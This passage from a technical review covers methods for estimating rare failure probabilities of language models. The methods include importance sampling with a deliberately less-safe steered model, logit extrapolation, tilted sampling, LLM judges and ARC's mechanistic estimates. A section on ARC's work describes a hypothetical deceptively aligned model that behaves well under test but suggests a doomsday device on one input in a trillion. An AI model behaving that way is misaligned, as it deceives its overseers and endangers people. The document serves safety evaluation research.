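The enormous losses of MHIS and ITGIS come largely from estimates of zero, and their size depends on $\varepsilon$. With the values used here, an estimate of zero gives a loss of between about 30 and 3,400 at $\alpha = 1.5$, and between about 3,000 and 30 million at $\alpha = 2$. The higher figures are for the more common tokens, where zero is further from the true probability. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the search methods changed sharply. GA-AMLS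 had the lowest loss for the one- and four-layer models at $\alpha = 1.5$ for every $\varepsilon$ tested, and QLD had the lowest loss at $\alpha = 2$ for every $\varepsilon$ at or above the value used in the table.

QLD's overestimates, which are largest for the rarest tokens, also incur large losses. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its average loss for the four-layer model equals the loss from a 650-fold error on every token. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few are far too low. Hexadecimal strings account for most of its loss on the two-layer model. Without them, its average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ would be 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

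This difference explains why the ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS reverses. Suppose one estimator is always 500 times too high, and another is exact for 90% of tokens but 1,000 times too low for the other 10%. Their average losses are 41 and 6 at $\alpha = 1.5$, so the second is better, but 5 and 99 at $\alpha = 2$, where the first is better.

At $\alpha = 1.5$, however, all four methods did worse than a fixed answer of $10^{-7}$. Every probability in the benchmark lies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, so that answer is never off by more than a factor of 100, and its penalty is at most 16.2 per token. A developer with a new model wouldn't know the range needed to choose this answer, but the comparison shows how inaccurate the uncorrected estimates still are.

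### Why the two rankings differ

Wu and Hilton measured how much an estimator's output, once corrected with known answers, reveals about the true probability, whereas Parulekar and Liu measured how good the uncorrected output is.

Search methods do well on the first measure because their positive estimates are informative and even their zeros help. A search is more likely to miss a rarer token, so a small number is a reasonable guess in place of a zero. Without this replacement, the zeros are disastrous. QLD also gains from the fit, which can remove a consistent overestimate. For the one-layer model, QLD's loss was about 8 at $\alpha = 2$, where the measure is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, and 1.70 after the fit, even though the figure of 8 comes from the repaired code.

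So MHIS and ITGIS are the better choice if the developer can calibrate them. Otherwise, QLD or GA-AMLS is better. The developer could calibrate on events common enough to measure, but the correction would also have to hold for much rarer ones. GA-AMLS isn't in the earlier ranking because it came later. Fitting three constants would probably help it less than it would help QLD, since the fit can remove a shared bias but not scatter.

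### Matching the score to the decision

In a release audit, underestimation is the more serious error because it can lead the developer to approve a dangerous model. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ of 3 to 6 and a $\gamma$ of 1 to 2, versus 1.5 and 0 for a neutral comparison of methods. Heavy penalties for underestimates favour QLD. But an audit must also be able to pass a safe model. If the target is $10^{-9}$ and the true rate is $10^{-11}$, a 500-fold overestimate gives $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and the model fails.

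When a developer divides effort among many possible failures, overestimates matter more, because they direct work to failures that are rarer than they seem. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does no harm, because the order stays the same. But QLD's error varies between failures. If it overestimates a rate of $10^{-6}$ by a factor of ten and a rate of $10^{-8}$ by a factor of a thousand, both appear to be $10^{-5}$.

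Parulekar and Liu recommend GA-AMLS where false alarms are a serious problem. That makes sense when each estimate is compared with a fixed threshold. It is less clearly right for ranking failures, because scatter in the errors can also change the ranking. The standard deviation of GA-AMLS's error across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and input distribution, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. GA-AMLS is also far slower than QLD, which matters if there are thousands of failures to compare.

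An average over tokens can also hide occasional bad failures by an estimator that is usually accurate on the same event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore repeats each estimate many times and reports the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95 per cent of the runs stay within. This is a better measure of a single run's reliability than average squared error, because a limited number of repetitions may not include the rare, huge errors that dominate that average. It does not show how bad the worst 5 per cent of runs are.

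### Noise in the reference values

The reference values come from naive sampling, so they are least accurate for the tokens that appeared least often in the $2^{32}$ runs.

| True probability | Expected appearances | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 429 | 5% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 43 | 15% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.3 | 48% |

Selecting tokens by these measurements biases the benchmark at its lower limit. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing five or more times. If it does, it enters the benchmark with a reference value more than twice its true probability, so an accurate estimate looks too low.

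This noise is too small to explain why the methods differ. Even for the rarest tokens, it is about 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the methods' own errors vary by 0.6 or more. It matters mainly when two methods have similar scores, or when a positive $\gamma$ gives extra weight to the tokens with the least reliable references.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size. They also grouped the tokens by number of appearances. Among tokens that had appeared 50 to 200 times, whose reference values are accurate to about 14 per cent, GA-AMLS had the lower loss at all three sizes (12 against 45 for the four-layer model). Among tokens that had appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models (10 against 31 for the four-layer model). Noisy references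 therefore don't fully explain GA-AMLS's advantage on rare tokens, but its overall lead depends on how many rare tokens the benchmark contains.

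## Estimating how often chat models give harmful replies

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the model generated one token at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the input. In safety tests of chat models, the developer chooses a request, the model generates up to several hundred tokens at a higher temperature, and a second model, usually called a *judge*, classifies the whole reply as harmful or not. The goal is to estimate $q(x)$, the probability of a harmful reply to one request $x$.

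### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues first measured how often chat models give harmful replies by naive sampling. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety test, without any *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each of five safety-trained models answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model judged each reply on a scale from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

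| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies per request can change which model looks safer. With few replies, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 replies it had answered more of them harmfully.

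Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful reply to 82 per cent of the requests. For each of these requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the model's rate of harmful replies. Lowering the bound to 3 in a million would take a million replies to every request.

### A less safe version of the model as the proposal

To reduce the number of replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their proposal is a less safe version of the same model, which they make by altering its activations while it writes so that it refuses less often. They can set the strength of the alteration. Each harmful reply $y$ then counts in proportion to its weight, which is a product with one factor per token:

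$$w(y) = \prod_{k} \frac{p(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}{r(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}$$

Here $p$ is the original model, $r$ is the less safe one, and $y_{<k}$ is the reply up to token $k$.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also makes their weights more uneven. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two effects. Let $h$ be the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful, and let $\chi^2$ measure how unevenly the proposal favours the different harmful replies. With $n$ replies, the relative error of the estimate is

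$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-h}{h} + \frac{\chi^2}{h}\right)}$$

Suppose half of the proposal's replies are harmful, and the logarithm of each token's factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For replies of 300 tokens, $\chi^2$ is about 19, and 1,000 replies give a relative error of 20 per cent. If the two models differ only on the first 20 tokens, $\chi^2$ is about 0.2 and the error is 4 per cent.

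Angell and colleagues use two methods to keep the weights from becoming extreme. One is to switch models partway through a reply, so that the less safe version writes the first tokens and the original model writes the rest. Each token after the switch contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. This works well if the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses.

The other device is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, giving the original model a share $a$. Each token's factor in the weight is then at most $1/a$. This protects less than a defensive mixture, which chooses one distribution for each reply and so bounds the reply's total weight. With $a = 0.5$, each factor is at most 2, but the factors of a 100-token reply can multiply to as much as $2^{100}$.

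The researchers therefore had to choose the strength of the alteration, the point of the switch and the share of the original model. They used the cross-entropy method, a four-step procedure that looks for the available proposal closest to the ideal one, which is the original model restricted to harmful replies.

1. Generate replies to about a tenth of the requests, drawing the settings at random for each reply.
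2. Keep the harmful replies and give each one its importance weight.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, add up the weighted log-probabilities of these replies.
4. Choose the combination with the highest total and use it for all requests.

The third step needs no new replies, because the model only computes the probabilities of existing text. For every model tested, the chosen settings gave a lower squared error than proposals that varied only the strength of the alteration. However, the method can judge settings only by the harmful replies found in the first step. If the original model can also be harmful in a way that none of the random settings brought out, covering it will not improve a proposal's total.

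### How much it saves

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the rates among 10,000 replies from the original model. They matched these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies by using importance sampling, and report estimating probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from only 500 replies.

That accuracy was measured against a reference that is itself imprecise at low rates. At a rate of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one harmful reply on average, so the reference has a relative error of about 100 per cent. The comparison also left out requests for which the reference was zero. A request with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has a 90 per cent chance of being left out, and if it is included, its reference is at least $10^{-4}$, or ten times the true rate. The experiment therefore supports the method down to about $10^{-4}$, but the much smaller estimates that the method sometimes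 gives remain unchecked.

The method also worked on requests that don't ask for anything harmful. The researchers estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each fault. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They used leading questions because the faults would have been too rare on ordinary ones to measure for comparison. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each reply for the fault and for coherence, and a reply counted only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was much rarer than invented facts in these tests.

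An outside test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* was less favourable. The paper proposes a rival method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished replies into groups, and resamples each group to the same size. If two of 100 replies look promising and form one of two groups, the method copies them until there are 50. These 50 split the pair's original weight of 0.02, so each counts as 0.0004 instead of 0.01. The estimate is unbiased however the replies are sorted, though poor sorting makes it noisier.

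The researchers ran both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per run, and averaged five runs. The last column below shows the typical error naive sampling would have on the same measure, calculated from the sample sizes and including noise in the reference.

| Type of request | Harmful share of 10,000 replies | Error, method of Angell and colleagues | Error, weighted ensemble | Expected error, naive sampling |
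|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 11% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 34% |

By this calculation, neither method clearly beat naive sampling. These failures are common enough for naive sampling to work, so the methods had little to gain. The test also may not have reproduced the original proposal well. A proposal can reduce the number of samples needed only if it makes the event more common, but on the disinformation request, the test's less safe version gave harmful replies 2.34 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the original model.

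The weighted ensemble did better on a rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story with a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With 14,336 samples per run, naive sampling would give an estimate of zero in 84 per cent of runs. The best version of the ensemble, which sorted early text by the model's activations and later text by the judge's score, did so in 3 per cent. However, it reduced the number of samples needed for a given variance by only about half, because its positive estimates still varied widely. Sorting by the judge's score throughout was worse than naive sampling, because the first few words of a story give the judge little information.

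### Rewordings and unseen requests

The estimates took less computation, so Angell and colleagues could test thousands of requests, including the 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. Some of the gaps between wordings are even wider than those for the question about xenophobic attitudes. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ with the original wording and 0.0015 with the worst rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates were zero and 0.14.

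An estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ from a few hundred replies may mean either that the model is very unlikely to answer harmfully or that the proposal missed the kind of harmful reply the model would usually give. Higher estimates are easier to check, and the researchers did so by naively sampling 100 replies to each wording of 100 of the requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, original wording | With the worst rewording |
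|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These new samples rule out the possibility that the worst rewordings were merely the luckiest estimates out of 25.

To predict the risk from unseen requests, the researchers used the share of tested requests below each level of risk. If a share $F(\tau)$ of them have a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

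$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The test set contained about 2,300 wordings. If one of them exceeds $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it is about 35 per cent. If none does, $F(\tau) = 1$ and the prediction is zero for any number of new requests. The formula therefore cannot forecast a risk higher than every risk in the test set. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such risks by fitting a curve to the tail. The two approaches can be combined, since better estimates for single requests could replace the fixed harmful sentence that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

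### Extending a line from the less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they don't reweight its replies. Their method, *Logit Path Extrapolation*, creates a series of models between the two and follows the failure rate along it. At every token, the program computes the logits of both models and combines them:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

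Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the less safe model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original. The method has three steps.

1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and go down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies each time, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Go back up in the same steps with a larger sample at each, up to 100 replies, and stop when none of them complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50 per cent, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$.

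Suppose the model complies 20 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, 6.3 per cent at 0.65 and 2 per cent at 0.7. Each step of 0.05 divides the rate by about 3.2, so the line reaches $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\alpha = 1$. The procedure takes about 600 replies, whereas naive sampling would need 50,000 to produce one harmful reply on average.

The estimate is rough, however. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it relies on about two harmful replies out of 100, and the line extends past the last point by three times the range the points cover. Even if the true relation is a straight line, chance variation in the three counts gives the estimate a standard error of about one order of magnitude.

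Pernice and Aranguri found experimentally that the logarithm of the probability is close to linear in $\alpha$, but they warn that it may not be in other settings. A simple case may explain why it is often close to linear. If the whole reply depends on one choice between two tokens, comply and refuse, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between their logits, which is linear in $\alpha$. When compliance is rare, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability is also nearly linear.

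Real replies involve many choices, so the curve can bend either way. Suppose there are two ways to comply. The first falls from 10 per cent at $\alpha = 0.6$ to $10^{-5}$ at $\alpha = 1$, and the second stays at $10^{-4}$ throughout. Only the first is common enough to affect the fit, so the line ends at about $10^{-5}$, one-eleventh of the true rate. The line ends too high if a harmful reply requires two choices in a row and the second becomes unlikely only near the original model, because the fitted points then reflect just the first choice.

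The test used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its refusals largely removed. The researchers started with 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, another public safety test, and kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 replies. They split these prompts by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 replies, and measured how well each method told the two groups apart. The score was the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the group with at least one compliant reply gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

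Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The result therefore supports using the method to find which prompts deserve a closer look, but is much weaker evidence about whether an estimated rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is correct. The groups of prompts used to calculate the AUROC are also imperfect, because a prompt with a true failure rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ has a 61 per cent chance of producing no failure in 100,000 replies and being counted among the prompts that never fail.

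The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model alone as the proposal, without the switching, mixing or choice of settings that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. Nobody has yet compared the best versions of the two methods on the same prompts with known failure rates.

### Sampling from tilted distributions

A less safe version of the model is unnecessary if there is a score that rises gradually towards the event. Dorman and colleagues adapted a method from statistical physics to this case. For a score $\phi(y)$ on a whole completion, they define the *tilted distribution*

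$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\; p(y)\, e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores, and a larger negative value favours them more strongly. MHIS tilts the distribution of inputs in the same way.

The sampler takes a random walk through completions. At each step it cuts the current completion at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts the new version, with score $\phi'$ in place of $\phi$, with probability

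$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi' - \phi)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = -1$, the sampler always accepts a new ending that scores higher, and accepts one that scores 2 lower about 14 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model generated the new ending. An outside researcher therefore doesn't need them, and could use the method through an ordinary paid interface that can continue a partial reply. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, and Pernice and Aranguri's requires the logits of two versions of the model.

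The researchers increase the tilt in stages, so that each stage begins near the completions it should sample. They then combine the samples from all the tilts. If a share $a_j$ of them come from tilt $\lambda_j$, each completion gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j\, e^{-\lambda_j \phi(y)} / Z(\lambda_j)}$$

The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are unknown, but the same samples provide one equation for each of them, and a program solves all the equations together.

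They tested this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. One question was how often it writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard index based on word and sentence length. They sampled at ten strengths of tilt in each direction, producing about 8 million completions, and compared the results with naive sampling of the same number of tokens. The tilted samples included scores that naive sampling never produced, and they allowed estimates of probability densities many times smaller than naive sampling could measure.

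The researchers had no independent check on their smallest estimates. When they doubled the length of the random walks, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they consider these estimates accurate only to within an order of magnitude. In a later comparison on events with known probabilities, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that the method produced no examples of events rarer than about $10^{-5}$. It attributes this to the method changing one completion step by step, which rarely leads to an isolated group of very different completions.

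Many of the hard-to-read stories also turned out to be one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than difficult prose. The index treats such a string as an extremely long word. Tilting favors whatever raises the score, whether or not the researcher intended it.

A verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" has no intermediate values to guide the sampler towards harmful completions, so Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a smoother score, such as the number of suspicious words. The tilt only guides the search, and a separate judge can still decide which completions count as harmful.

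### What the judge counts as harmful

Every estimate of this kind measures how often the judge flags a reply. The share of requests with at least one flag in 10,000 replies is especially sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests.

The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that false alarms were rarer than that. For 82 per cent of Olmo's requests, the same judge flagged none of the 10,000 replies, which would be very unlikely if the false-alarm rate were much above 2 in 100,000. False alarms alone could explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74 per cent only if their rate were about seven times higher. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two models may word their refusals differently and the judge may wrongly flag one style more often.

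False alarms can also make importance sampling disagree with naive sampling. The original model refuses most of the time, so naive sampling includes any refusals that the judge mistakenly flags as harmful. Importance sampling draws replies from a less safe version that seldom refuses, so it usually misses these false alarms and may give one a very large weight when it appears.

The cutoff also affects the estimated rate. In one example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request about forged documents with a legal warning followed by general information. The judge scored this reply at exactly 0.75, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have classified it as harmless. Pernice and Aranguri used a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and counted compliance, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Angell and colleagues.

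A developer may also change the definition of harm after collecting the samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tested this on toxic stories by lowering the cutoff and reusing the old samples.

| Method | Estimate with the original cutoff | Estimate with the lowest cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from about a million samples | $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
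| Method of Angell and colleagues | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Weighted ensemble | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The proposal had concentrated on stories that met the old definition and produced too few milder ones. Its estimate for the new definition was 58 per cent too low, although it had been accurate for the old one. A developer using a specialised proposal would have to build a new proposal whenever the definition of harm widens. The weighted ensemble avoids this problem because the original model writes all of its text.

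### From single replies to agents

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. A single unlikely series of steps might delete a company's database, even though each step may look acceptable on its own.

The formulas extend fairly easily to conversations of several turns and to models that reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues show that for a conversation of several turns, the weight is the product of the ratios for the model's turns. A simulated user writes the other turns in the same way whichever model is running, so those probabilities cancel. The same would be true of a simulated computer that returns the results of an agent's commands. For a model that reasons first, the weight must include the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues did not test either extension, and the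 estimate would hold only for users and computers that behave like the simulated ones.

The weights are much harder to control in long runs, and an agent can easily write many thousands of tokens. If the proposal makes every token of some harmful run 2 per cent less likely than the original model does, the weight of that run after 1,000 tokens is about 590 million.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tries to limit this by training the proposal. The method starts from the original model and adjusts the weights to make the event more common, while a penalty keeps each token's probabilities close to the original ones. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to construct their proposal, and there may be none for a very rare failure. This method needs no examples because a separate score guides the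 training.

The score needn't match the event exactly. If the feared event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the score could reward any attempt to delete data. Many of those attempts would fail for lack of permission, and the judge would count them as harmless. A score that is too narrow is a bigger problem, because the proposal undersamples some of the ways the event can happen, which usually makes the estimate too low.

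The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, using more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$, for which they had independent reference probabilities. For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens appear, with probabilities from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of repeated estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference on average. This tests estimates of small probabilities much more strictly than any of the studies of harmful replies, but neither model was acting as an agent, and whether a token appears is far easier to score than whether an agent has destroyed something important.

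Logit Path Extrapolation doesn't use weights, so long runs don't cause the same instability. Pernice and Aranguri propose applying it to any pass-or-fail test, such as an automated attack over several turns of conversation. The developer would run the whole test at several values of $\alpha$ and extend the line to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri haven't tried this, and the line can bend when a failure requires several unlikely choices in a row, as an agent's failures often do.

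## Estimating from the network's structure instead of from samples

The estimators described so far all require running the model. Even QLD, a first step towards using a model's internal structure, starts from 65,536 sampled activations. A *mechanistic estimate* is computed from the network's weights and structure, in principle without running the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues such estimates mainly to catch models that hide bad behaviour from tests.

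### Deceptive alignment as the test case

Suppose a deceptively aligned model behaves well in tests, except that it fails to recognise one test input in a trillion as a test and suggests a doomsday device. Testers who try a billion inputs have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. But the model's failure rate is far above a harmless model's, because a working plan for a catastrophe is too complex to arise by accident. The Alignment Research Center concludes that even a very inaccurate estimate could distinguish the two models, since it would only have to show that the model acts catastrophically on purpose under some conditions.

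ARC illustrates the approach with a detector that flags an action only if it scores too high in 20 respects at once. Suppose that for each respect, researchers find a feature inside the model that produces the high score, and that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

Naive sampling could not measure this probability, but 10,000 runs would determine each feature's frequency to within about 10 per cent, and the product of those frequencies to within about 50 per cent.

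Multiplying the features' probabilities relies on the assumption that they are independent, which is least plausible for a model that acts on purpose. If the model decides to build the weapon on one input in a trillion, and that decision activates all 20 features, the true probability is at least $10^{-12}$, and the product is too low by at least 28 orders of magnitude. A useful estimator therefore has to find the common cause as well as the features.

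### Carrying a distribution through the layers

In 2024 ARC proposed treating the model and the detector as one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator passes a distribution of inputs through this network instead of single inputs.

1. Choose a family of distributions that is easy to describe, and pick the member that represents the inputs.
2. Find the member of the family that best matches what the next layer does to that distribution.
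3. Repeat this for every layer, then read off the probability of a 1 at the end.

The simplest useful family is the multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. A mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe it completely. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by a weight matrix $W$ changes its mean to exactly $W\mu$ and its covariance to exactly $W\Sigma W^\top$. The difficulty comes from the *activation function*, the non-linear function that a network applies to each number between matrix multiplications. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

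If the ReLU's input $Z$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. For $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean output is 0.399 and the mean square is 0.5, so the variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. The method then treats the output as a new bell curve with mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584. Of all bell curves, this one is closest to the true output distribution in KL divergence.

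The fitted bell curve is still a poor match in the tail. The ReLU's output exceeds 3 exactly when its input does, which happens with probability 0.00135. The fitted curve gives $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is too low by a factor of about 320. It also assigns a 25 per cent probability to negative outputs, which a ReLU can never produce.

The match improves when the next layer adds up many such outputs, because sums of many independent numbers tend towards a bell curve. One measure of the remaining difference is *skewness*, which is zero for any symmetric distribution. It is 1.64 for the single ReLU and 0.10 for an equally weighted sum of 256 independent ones. Even a skewness of 0.10 raises the probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations by about half, and makes exceeding it by five standard deviations more than four times as likely.

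ARC's other family represents an activation vector as a sum of features, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where each $v_j$ is a fixed direction and the strengths $a_j$ vary independently. Researchers usually find such features by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct sampled activations from a few active features. If no sample contains a catastrophe, the autoencoder may never learn the features that would indicate one. ARC's version calculates each layer's features from the distribution at the previous layer, so it could in principle include features too rare to appear in samples.

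But it chooses the features by minimising a KL divergence, which is an average. A feature for "lethality" that is almost never active would hardly improve the fit, so the method could leave it out for the same reason that training neglects rare failures. ARC left finding a better measure of fit as an open problem, and acknowledged in 2024 that none of its experiments had outperformed importance sampling.

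### Matching the accuracy of sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a mechanistic method can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling, in the same time. The method gets the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of how the network works. If it runs for about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, its estimate $G$ has to satisfy

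$$\left(G - \mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$$

on average. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of naive sampling with the same number of runs.

The explanation $\pi$ is a formal object that may be as large as the network, and no person could follow it. To prevent it from simply containing the answer, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen versions of the question.

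"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example of how it differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes strings of $n$ bits, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the known structure suggests that the other inputs also give 1. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

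Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. If an event has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the method has time for a million runs, the formula allows an error of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, about 30 times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be acceptable. ARC hopes that a method which matches sampling even on networks with little structure will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

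An explanation has to be found before it can be used. A second version of the conjecture therefore says that another algorithm can follow the training run and build the explanation step by step, in about the time that training takes. This would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Cumulants in wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the principle on untrained networks. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates weight matrices with activation functions and has none of a transformer's other parts. The task was to estimate each output's average over inputs made of independent standard normal numbers, for one particular set of random weights.

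Their method, *cumulant propagation*, extends the Gaussian method by tracking statistics called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure how three quantities vary together:

$$\kappa(X_i, X_j, X_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)(X_k-\mu_k)\right]$$

When $i = j = k$, this is the skewness before rescaling. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so these higher cumulants describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer, up to a chosen order $K$. With $K = 2$, it is essentially the Gaussian method.

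At a weight matrix, each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old ones, and the update is exact. At an activation function, the method uses a series whose early terms matter most when covariances are small. For example, if the inputs to two ReLUs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.2, the first term multiplies that covariance by one half for each ReLU, which gives an output covariance of 0.05. The exact value is 0.053.

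For a variance, the same term gives 0.25, but the correct value is 0.341. This error would remain at any width, because variances don't shrink as a random network gets wider, while covariances between different units do. The method therefore calculates variances separately, and for odd $K$ it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. In experiments without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method lost its advantage over sampling.

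With the adjustments, the mean squared error is proportional to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the layer width. At $K = 3$, doubling the width divides the error by eight. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the most efficient version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked in experiments with ReLUs and two other common activation functions.

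The experiments used networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and $K$ from 1 to 4. The reference values came from about 17 billion runs per network. At width 256, the most efficient versions compared with sampling as follows.

| Hidden layers | Result for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times lower |
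| 8 | Worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

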